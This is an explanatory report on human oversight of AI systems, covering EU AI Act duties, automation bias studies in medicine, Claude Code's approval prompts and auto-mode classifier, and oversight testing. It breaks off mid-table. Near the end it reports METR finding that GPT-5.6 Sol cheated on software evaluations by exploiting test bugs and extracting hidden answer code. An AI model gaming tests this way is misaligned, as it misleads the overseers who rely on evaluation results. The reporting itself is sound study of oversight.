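Because both people have to confirm a match, either can stop a false one. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But either can also block a correct match. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will reject 19% of them. Requiring two confirmations may therefore help when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but do harm when the system is searching for a missing child.

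The reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because face recognition tends to pick out people who look alike. Suppose 20% of the false matches are such close look-alikes that both reviewers always confirm them, and each reviewer confirms one in eight of the rest. Each still confirms 30% overall, but both confirm the same false match about 21% of the time, instead of the 9% expected if their mistakes were independent. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would prevent copying, but it would not make look-alikes easier to tell apart.

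The requirement for two checks does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. When police search recorded material, Article 26 still prohibits them from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence.

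### What the deployer has to do

The provider designs the oversight controls, but the deployer chooses who uses them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The article does not specify how many cases one person may oversee or how much time they should have for each, though a regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of "necessary support".

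Deployers must also:

- make sure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months
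- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace
- tell people when a system in an area such as hiring or credit helps to make decisions about them.

Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU's database and must not use it if it is missing.

The duty to suspend a risky system depends on the deployer finding out about the risk. A deployer that never checks its overseers' decisions against later outcomes may have no reason to suspect a problem. The monitoring duty should prevent this, but the deployer monitors on the basis of the provider's instructions. If those instructions require only checks that the system is running, the deployer could follow them and still not notice that the system was getting worse.

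### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

The literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and the amending law weakened it. The 2024 text, reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people who operate and use AI systems for them. Since 27 July 2026, they have instead had to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

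Legislators said that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The practical difference may be small, since the old wording required only best efforts and did not define how much staff had to know. But under that wording, an employee or regulator could have asked whether staff knew enough. Under the new text, a company that offers a relevant course may comply even if its staff learn little from it.

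Overseers of high-risk systems will need more than the supporting measures in Article 4, because Article 26 still requires "necessary" competence and training. A bank could not use Article 4's softer wording to justify an untrained overseer. Until December 2027, though, the AI Act requires only the supporting measures, even for staff who already use AI to judge loan applications.

### A draft standard for oversight

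Article 14 leaves providers to work out what effective oversight means for their product. European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3, that should make that requirement more concrete. DIN, Germany's standards body, sells the English version of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and publishes its table of contents, which shows how the drafters have divided the subject.

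The draft has three categories of oversight measure: *retrospective review*, in which a person examines what the system has already done; *alert-triggered intervention*, in which an alert calls a person in; and *continuous monitoring*, in which a person watches the system as it works. Retrospective review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, and people who monitor a usually reliable system tend to become complacent.

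Alerts save the overseer attention, but they add a step at which oversight can fail. If alerts flag 70% of a system's errors and the overseer corrects 60% of those flagged, oversight corrects only 42% of all errors. The overseer may also assume that a case without an alert has no errors, as Skitka's research on errors of omission would suggest. A provider could combine categories of oversight, for example by using alerts for urgent cases and later reviewing a random sample of the cases that raised no alert.

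Other headings in the draft cover problems that Article 14 does not name, including how much time an overseer has to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. The draft also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing output, and for moving to a safe state. For biometric identification, it covers technical ways to block unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

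Its treatment of automation bias covers both awareness and testing. That division is promising because a provider can make every overseer aware of the bias with a training slide and still not reduce it. A test would have to show people wrong outputs from the system and count how often they followed them. The testing clause's effect will depend on who has to run the test, whether the participants resemble real overseers, and what result counts as a failure.

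The draft does not yet give providers any legal protection. DIN opened it to public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The responsible European committee must deal with the comments, and national standards bodies normally vote on the final text before publication. Providers that follow the standard will gain a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. Providers may comply in other ways, so they would have to meet Article 14 once it applies, even if the standard were unfinished.

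### Who is responsible for a bias with several causes?

Suppose an overseer approves a wrong decision because she relied too much on the AI system. The error was in her judgment, but the screen the provider designed or the workload her employer set may have contributed to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask which of the two companies broke the law and how anyone could prove it.

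As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of the bias, because the Act follows the EU's approach to product safety, which focuses on the manufacturer. But the provider mainly controls the interface and the instructions, and research links automation bias to many factors outside the provider's control, including tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

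The causes may also reinforce each other. In a hypothetical benefits office, the provider's screen has "approve" already selected, and the employer expects each official to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The invented figures below show the share of the system's errors that officials miss.

| | Neutral screen | "Approve" already selected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 20% | 30% |
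| 400 files a day | 30% | 60% |

The provider can truthfully argue that a normal workload would halve the misses, from 60% to 30%. The employer can argue just as truthfully that a neutral screen would do the same. If the law held only one party responsible, each could blame the other.

Laux and Ruschemeier think providers and deployers should each be responsible for the causes they control. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but they argue that the competence, training and support it requires should include what an overseer needs to stay aware of the bias. This is an interpretation that no court could have confirmed yet, because the duties have not started. Their reading fits the facts better than putting the whole burden on the provider. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise how the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on organisational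 oversight and how long oversight should last.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough if it has no effect, because the article also requires oversight to be effective. They would prefer the law to require measures that reduce the bias, including some that do not raise awareness, such as a lighter workload.

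The provider can reasonably reply that the article asks for what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that it cannot guarantee how a tired official in someone else's office will behave. This reply and the argument it answers can both be right if regulators judge the provider by how it designed the system, such as whether it tested the preselected "approve" button on realistic users, and judge the employer by the conditions it created. An official's mistake would then be a reason to investigate both the provider and the employer, but would not automatically prove that either had breached the rules.

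Laux and Ruschemeier warn that stronger duties could also lead providers to protect themselves by designing systems that encourage overseers to reject output too often. Much of the harm from the extra errors would fall on the deployer and on the people affected when overseers reverse correct decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have left this error unaddressed because they chose to put human autonomy first, even if that means accepting some human mistakes.

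### How could anyone prove a breach?

A regulator would first have to show that automation bias had occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision will rarely be enough, because psychologists usually identify a bias from many decisions. Suppose that doctors misread a certain kind of scan 40% of the time when working alone, and 60% of the time when software suggests the wrong answer. The software clearly makes them worse, but if its wrong suggestions never prevent an error, it causes only 20 of every 60 misreadings. For any one misread scan, there is then a one-in-three chance that the doctor would have read it correctly without the software. A court that asked whether the software "more likely than not" caused the error would have to answer no in every case.

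A regulator could avoid this problem by asking whether the oversight arrangement makes people more likely to follow wrong output, rather than what caused one decision. An experiment could answer that question, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect re-enacting an oversight process after the event to be too expensive and slow in most cases. A standard test for automation bias might be cheaper, though they are cautious about it because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

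They therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight. An expert could look at what the provider told overseers, how many cases they handled and how quickly they approved them. A log showing that an official approved 50 complex files at ten-second intervals would be strong evidence that she did not read them, but weaker evidence of automation bias, since she might have been equally careless without the software. The log would also be available only if somebody kept it. Article 26 requires most deployers to keep logs for six months, and a person wrongly refused a benefit may take longer than that to find a lawyer.

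Sometimes nobody can establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a hiring system's provider treats its results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. But one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may decide that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law does not bind the employer to the provider's threshold. An overseer who accepts the list may therefore have made no error, and if so, she has not relied too much on a wrong output.

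Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standard should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies would have to keep up with it. They see testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but in 2025 they doubted that legislators or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper, and it would be easier to enforce because an inspector can see a preselected button or a quota of 400 files without reconstructing what an official was thinking.

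### Judging the decision instead of the system

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still count as automated under the GDPR. This is because the test in the SCHUFA judgment is how heavily the final decision relied on the machine, whereas the AI Act regulates the design and staffing of oversight. A bank could have a compliant system and a trained overseer and still issue refusals that are in effect automated.

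Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases pass. Unlike Article 14, the Act does not list the abilities a human reviewer needs. But an organisation could not pass the test merely by showing that its reviewer had an override button if she never considered whether to use it.

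A decision that fails the UK test is usually still lawful, because the Act allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them. Oversight therefore depends on complaints. If 100 people receive a wrong automated refusal and 20 of them contest it, even a perfect reviewer can correct only 20 errors. People who assume the computer was right may be the least likely to complain.

California's 2026 rule bars employers from leaving the decision to fire a worker to AI alone. A complaint procedure would protect workers less well, since they may have lost several weeks' pay by the time anyone reviews the case. But any ban on AI-only decisions raises the question of how much a person has to do. If a signature is enough, a manager can approve the software's list of names in a minute, and the company can present the dismissals as human decisions.

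Under SB 7, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, an employer that relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss a worker would have had to appoint a human reviewer. The reviewer would have examined the output and gathered other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation. This requirement fits the explanation of automation bias as a shortcut. It is also easier to check whether a reviewer opened a file than to check her state of mind. She might still defer to the software after reading the file, as some of the pathologists did after making their own estimates, but she would have had a chance to see that the software was wrong.

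## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify what share of a system's errors an overseer must catch. Researchers have measured the share that doctors and software testers catch, and it is often low. Carelessness is part of the reason, but a few errors among many correct outputs are also hard for anyone to find.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

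Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise. An overseer either flags an output or accepts it, so there are four possible results:

| | Overseer flags it | Overseer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
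| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. An overseer who catches half of the wrong outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will find 10 errors and raise 49 false alarms, so only 17% of her flags will be correct.

The overseer's effect on the number of errors depends on what happens to the outputs she flags. If they are yes-or-no decisions and she reverses them all, she will correct 10 errors and introduce 49, so the number of wrong decisions will rise from 20 to 59. If each flagged output instead gets a thorough second review that always finds the right answer, the number of wrong decisions will fall to 10, but this will take 59 reviews. If the system got 20% of its decisions wrong, the same overseer would reduce errors even by reversing everything she flagged, because she would correct 100 errors and introduce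 40.

Langer and colleagues distinguish an overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her *response bias*, which is how readily she reports an error when she suspects one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

Sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. In the example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so her sensitivity is 1.64. Someone who flagged outputs at random would have equal rates and score zero.

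The table shows what happens if her sensitivity stays the same but she becomes more or less willing to flag outputs. The last column shows how harmful a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for each habit to be best.

| How readily she flags | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Best if a miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rarely | about 1 | about 1 | 1 false alarm |
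| As in the example | 10 | 49 | about 13 false alarms |
| Readily | 16 | about 207 | about 50 false alarms |

A warning about automation bias may make the overseer flag more outputs without making her better at telling which are wrong. To catch 16 errors with only 49 false alarms, she would need higher sensitivity, which might come from more time, better information or more expertise.

The same analysis works for unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell whether a flag is a hit or a false alarm.

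### Why rare errors are hard to catch

When only one output in 50 is wrong, a slight suspicion is much more likely to be a false alarm than a real error. An overseer who considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad should therefore flag almost nothing, and will catch about one error in 20. This is a reasonable response to rare errors, though it may look like inattention. It becomes dangerous if she flags just as little when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with cancer.

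Rare errors also make it harder to stay attentive and to learn. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong, someone who reviews 50 a day will encounter an error about once every 20 working days. She gets little practice at recognising errors, and if nobody tells her about the ones she missed, she will think her record is perfect. Complacency makes this worse if she has other work to do.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. Engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, quotes her conclusion that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her conclusion is too strong for outputs that are easier to check than to produce, such as a marked spot on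 a scan, but it fits better when checking an answer takes as much skill as working it out.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists would notice wrong advice about breast scans. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

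| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns includes any help from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. The researchers made up the AI system and set it to be wrong far more often than systems in clinical use are. No patient's care depended on the ratings.

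Doctors may be misled as easily by people as by AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Readers can also overlook a cancer because the AI has not marked it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. When the AI missed the cancer, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% without AI help to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at the relevant areas. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

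Even so, AI can improve screening overall. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44% with no loss of specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared.

These results are compatible. Suppose an AI marks 80 of 100 cancers, and readers find 95% of the marked ones but only 39% of the others. They will find about 84 cancers, compared with 74 for readers without AI. A hospital that judged its radiologists only by how many AI errors they caught could miss this improvement. But the patients whose cancers the AI failed to mark would have been better off without it.

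Wrong advice also affects how doctors diagnose written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed recommendations.

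If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points, twice the overall difference. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been even larger.

The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead these doctors after training. It cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with a chatbot that was wrong on half the cases did worse than they would have done alone.

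### Can people take over when the AI is off?

Catching errors is only one part of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also include *handover*, in which a person takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits. That person must still have the skill to do the work unaided.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether doctors can catch AI errors in colonoscopy. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

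Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures. It also reports that once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Doctors therefore could not have reserved the software for certain patients, which might otherwise have explained part of the fall in detection.

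But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the mix of patients or something else at the centres could have changed over those months. The researchers still found lower detection after the software arrived when they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unmeasured differences. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected that overreliance was partly responsible, Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune. The detection rates alone don't show whether doctors had lost skill or paid less attention without the marks, nor do they show whether the effect lasted.

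Some evidence points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' colonoscopy study, calls the study's results a reassuring sign about this kind of software. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use.

If that gain of 14.4 points and the Polish loss of 6 points both applied at one hospital, it would detect more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than about 29% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 20.4). This is a rough guide, since the two studies had different patients and starting rates. A hospital that uses the software almost all the time would be little affected by the loss until the software fails and its doctors have to rely on their unaided skill.

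### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software developers do a more repetitive kind of oversight when they use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on their computers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because a perfect overseer would also have approved 97% if that share of the requests had been safe.

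A controlled test gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

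The decline is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always safe. But unless the dangerous command came at a random moment, part of the decline could have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly reached 50 requests sooner and so made up more of the later group.

Users approved plans less readily than commands. When Claude Code presented a plan for a piece of work, they rejected it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than commands, and a developer can compare a plan with what she wants without imagining how it might do damage. The 39% does not measure how often users catch errors, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing her mind.

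Anthropic published these figures to justify making "auto mode" the default for many customers, which it began doing in August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, so the user no longer has to approve it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

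That comparison counts only the unsafe commands that were caught or missed. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may not have known what belonged in the projects. This may have made them less careful than developers usually are, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

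Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

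Even without the classifier, many users would not have reviewed actions carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would leave them with fewer but more important decisions.

Experienced users may already have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code act without individual approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more. This approach takes less attention, but it works only if users notice the trouble before the agent does something irreversible. Users may also interrupt because they have thought of a better idea, so the higher rate does not prove that experienced users catch more errors.

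### Do people and AI do better together?

Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding goal of oversight *synergy*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

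Human-AI combinations tended to gain performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose it when the AI was better. To improve on a system, a person has to know which of its outputs to reject, and someone who is worse at the task will often be worse at that too. Combinations also lost performance on decision tasks, the kind most oversight duties involve, while the results for creating content were more favourable.

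Doctors who use an AI system can do worse than the system alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources and 76% for those who also had GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test these explanations. It did show that an organisation cannot predict how well doctors will perform with an AI system from how well the system performs alone.

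Later work is more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work on patient-care tasks. It also cites research suggesting that doctors benefit more when they receive AI training or when the software is part of a collaborative process.

Evidence from real consultations also suggests that doctors do not simply copy a chatbot. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. But similar notes do not show that the doctors would have caught a wrong suggestion.

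People sometimes catch AI errors in real work. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, discusses a study of staff who screened reports of possible child abuse or neglect with help from a risk score. When the software displayed a wrong score, they were less likely to follow its recommendation. They could check the score against information in the report, whereas an overseer who sees only the system's output has nothing to compare it with.

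### What the EDPS considers too optimistic

The EDPS lists a dozen assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. For example, designers may assume that the system will meet only the conditions they planned for, or that it will hand unusual cases to a person. But a system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it will hand the case over only if someone has built in a way to do so. An overseer who waits for an alert will then miss the cases that most need human review.

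The EDPS also rejects the assumptions that automated recommendations leave human judgement unaffected and that a decision is not automated as long as a person makes it at the end. It doubts that explanations will reliably help overseers. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, accuracy fell when wrong recommendations about antidepressants came with limited but easily understood explanations.

The EDPS also calls it misleading to assume that people and machines work better together. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support the view that they don't always do so. The opposite assumption would be just as wrong, since people working with AI in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with less work.

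Even an overseer who detects an error may lack the authority or means to overrule the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

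Organisations also tend to assume that overseers know what to do and are in a fit state to do it. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that she was distracted and that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Making drivers responsible for the car does not make them alert after many uneventful hours.

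Even capable overseers may not want to protect the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on automated comparisons of income data. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Telling them about automation bias would not have changed those incentives.

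Experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, support this point about motives. About 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with a system designed to reduce bias and others with one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In signal detection terms, their choices showed no sensitivity to unfairness, although they may have recognised it and decided not to act.

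To avoid these problems, the EDPS adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff show why all four matter, but because the EDPS's cases are all failures, they can't be used to estimate how often oversight breaks down.

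The EDPS also warns against using oversight to excuse a defective system, because defects may be too subtle for an overseer to notice. Sánchez describes a US health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse who reviewed one patient at a time could easily have found every score plausible.

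Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people such as developers examine results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. They add another layer for compliance staff, who enforce legal and contractual duties. Extra layers could catch different errors, but only if each group has the data it needs and the power to act on what it finds.

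### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checking oversight on paper with measuring whether it works. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received adequate training, has been told about her tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. Such a list is cheap and easy to audit, but an organisation could pass it with overseers who catch almost no errors. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, which would count in their favour on such a checklist, but planted errors still misled them.

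In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected errors, intervened when necessary and made the right corrections. Such a test gives direct evidence but takes time and expertise. Its results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would not catch an organisation with clear paperwork but poor oversight.

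Testing whether overseers catch AI errors takes longer when errors are rare. A tester needs about 96 errors to estimate the share that overseers catch. If 2% of outputs are wrong, overseers would have to review about 4,800 outputs, which would take five people reviewing 50 a day each about 19 working days. The tester could plant 96 errors among 960 outputs and finish in four days, but at least 10% of the outputs would then be wrong, and overseers who noticed this might become more alert than they are in normal work.

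A more realistic way to test overseers would be to plant occasional errors in their ordinary work over several months, as long as someone removed the errors before they affected anyone. The tester would also have to count how often overseers rejected correct outputs, since a team could otherwise pass by rejecting nearly everything. The pass mark would have to depend on the harm from each kind of mistake. Catching half of all errors might be good enough for sorting post but not for reading medical scans.

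Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Companies would also be unsure whether they were following the law, especially small ones that cannot afford a compliance department. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias may eventually help. Providers could bear some of the cost of testing by testing an interface once for all their customers. Each customer would still need to find out how well its own staff use that interface at the pace it expects of them.

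## Can documentation make trust match performance?

Overseers who know where a system tends to fail can concentrate their checks there, and buyers who know how the provider tested it can judge whether the results apply to their own cases. Both depend on the provider's documentation. *Calibrated documentation* lets readers match their trust to a system's performance by stating the system's intended use, its accuracy under different conditions and for different groups of people, the margin of error around each figure, known failures, and anything the provider did not test.

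### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a company sells a program that checks retinal photographs for an eye disease, and advertises it as "95% accurate". That accuracy doesn't mean the program can detect the disease. If 1% of people have it, a program that classified everyone as healthy would be 99% accurate.

Suppose, then, that the program finds 95% of the people who have the disease and correctly clears 95% of those who do not. Its accuracy is now 95% wherever a doctor uses it, but, as with the sepsis alerts, the meaning of a positive result depends on the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease. If the base rate is *p*, then:

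Share of positive results that are right = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The table shows what happens when doctors use the program on 10,000 people in two different settings.

| | Eye clinic (20% have the disease) | General screening (1% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Cases found | 1,900 | 95 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Positive results that are right | 83% | 16% |
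| Negative results that are right | 98.7% | 99.95% |

The program makes 500 errors in each setting. A doctor at the clinic can reasonably treat a positive result as probable disease, but a doctor who did so in general screening would be wrong in about five cases out of six. With these rates, a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above 5%.

Whether the program is worth using also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In general screening, it raises about 5.2 false alarms for each case it finds. That is worthwhile if missing a case does as much harm as 20 unnecessary appointments. If missing a case does only as much harm as four, screening with this program is worse than not screening at all. At the clinic, the program raises only about 0.2 false alarms per case found, so it would be worth using either way.

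A calibrated version of the company's claim might read:

> In 2025, the company tested version 3.2 on 2,000 adults aged 40 to 75 at three city eye clinics. Of these, 400 (20%) had the disease. The program found 380 of the 400 (95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 97%) and correctly cleared 1,520 of the other 1,600 (95%, interval 94% to 96%). It found only 30 of the 40 patients who had both the disease and cataracts (75%, interval 60% to 86%). About 83% of positive results in this test were right, but about 16% would be right if 1% of patients had the disease. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary specialist appointment, and a missed case can delay treatment by a year. The company has not tested the program on people under 40 or on photographs from hand-held cameras.

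The sentence about cataracts may be the most useful one for an overseer. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients had cataracts, and false alarms were as common among them as among the other patients. The program would have given negative results to about 162 of the patients with cataracts, including 10 who had the disease. A doctor could find half of the 20 missed cases by re-examining only those 162 patients, about a tenth of all those with negative results.

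The confidence intervals reflect only chance variation in who was in the test. General screening would probably include more people with early disease, whose photographs may be harder to read, so even the 16% figure could be too high. Readers can spot this problem only because the statement includes the names of the clinics and the base rate.

### One model, three results

A figure can also depend on a scoring rule that the reader never sees. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take.

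METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
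|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
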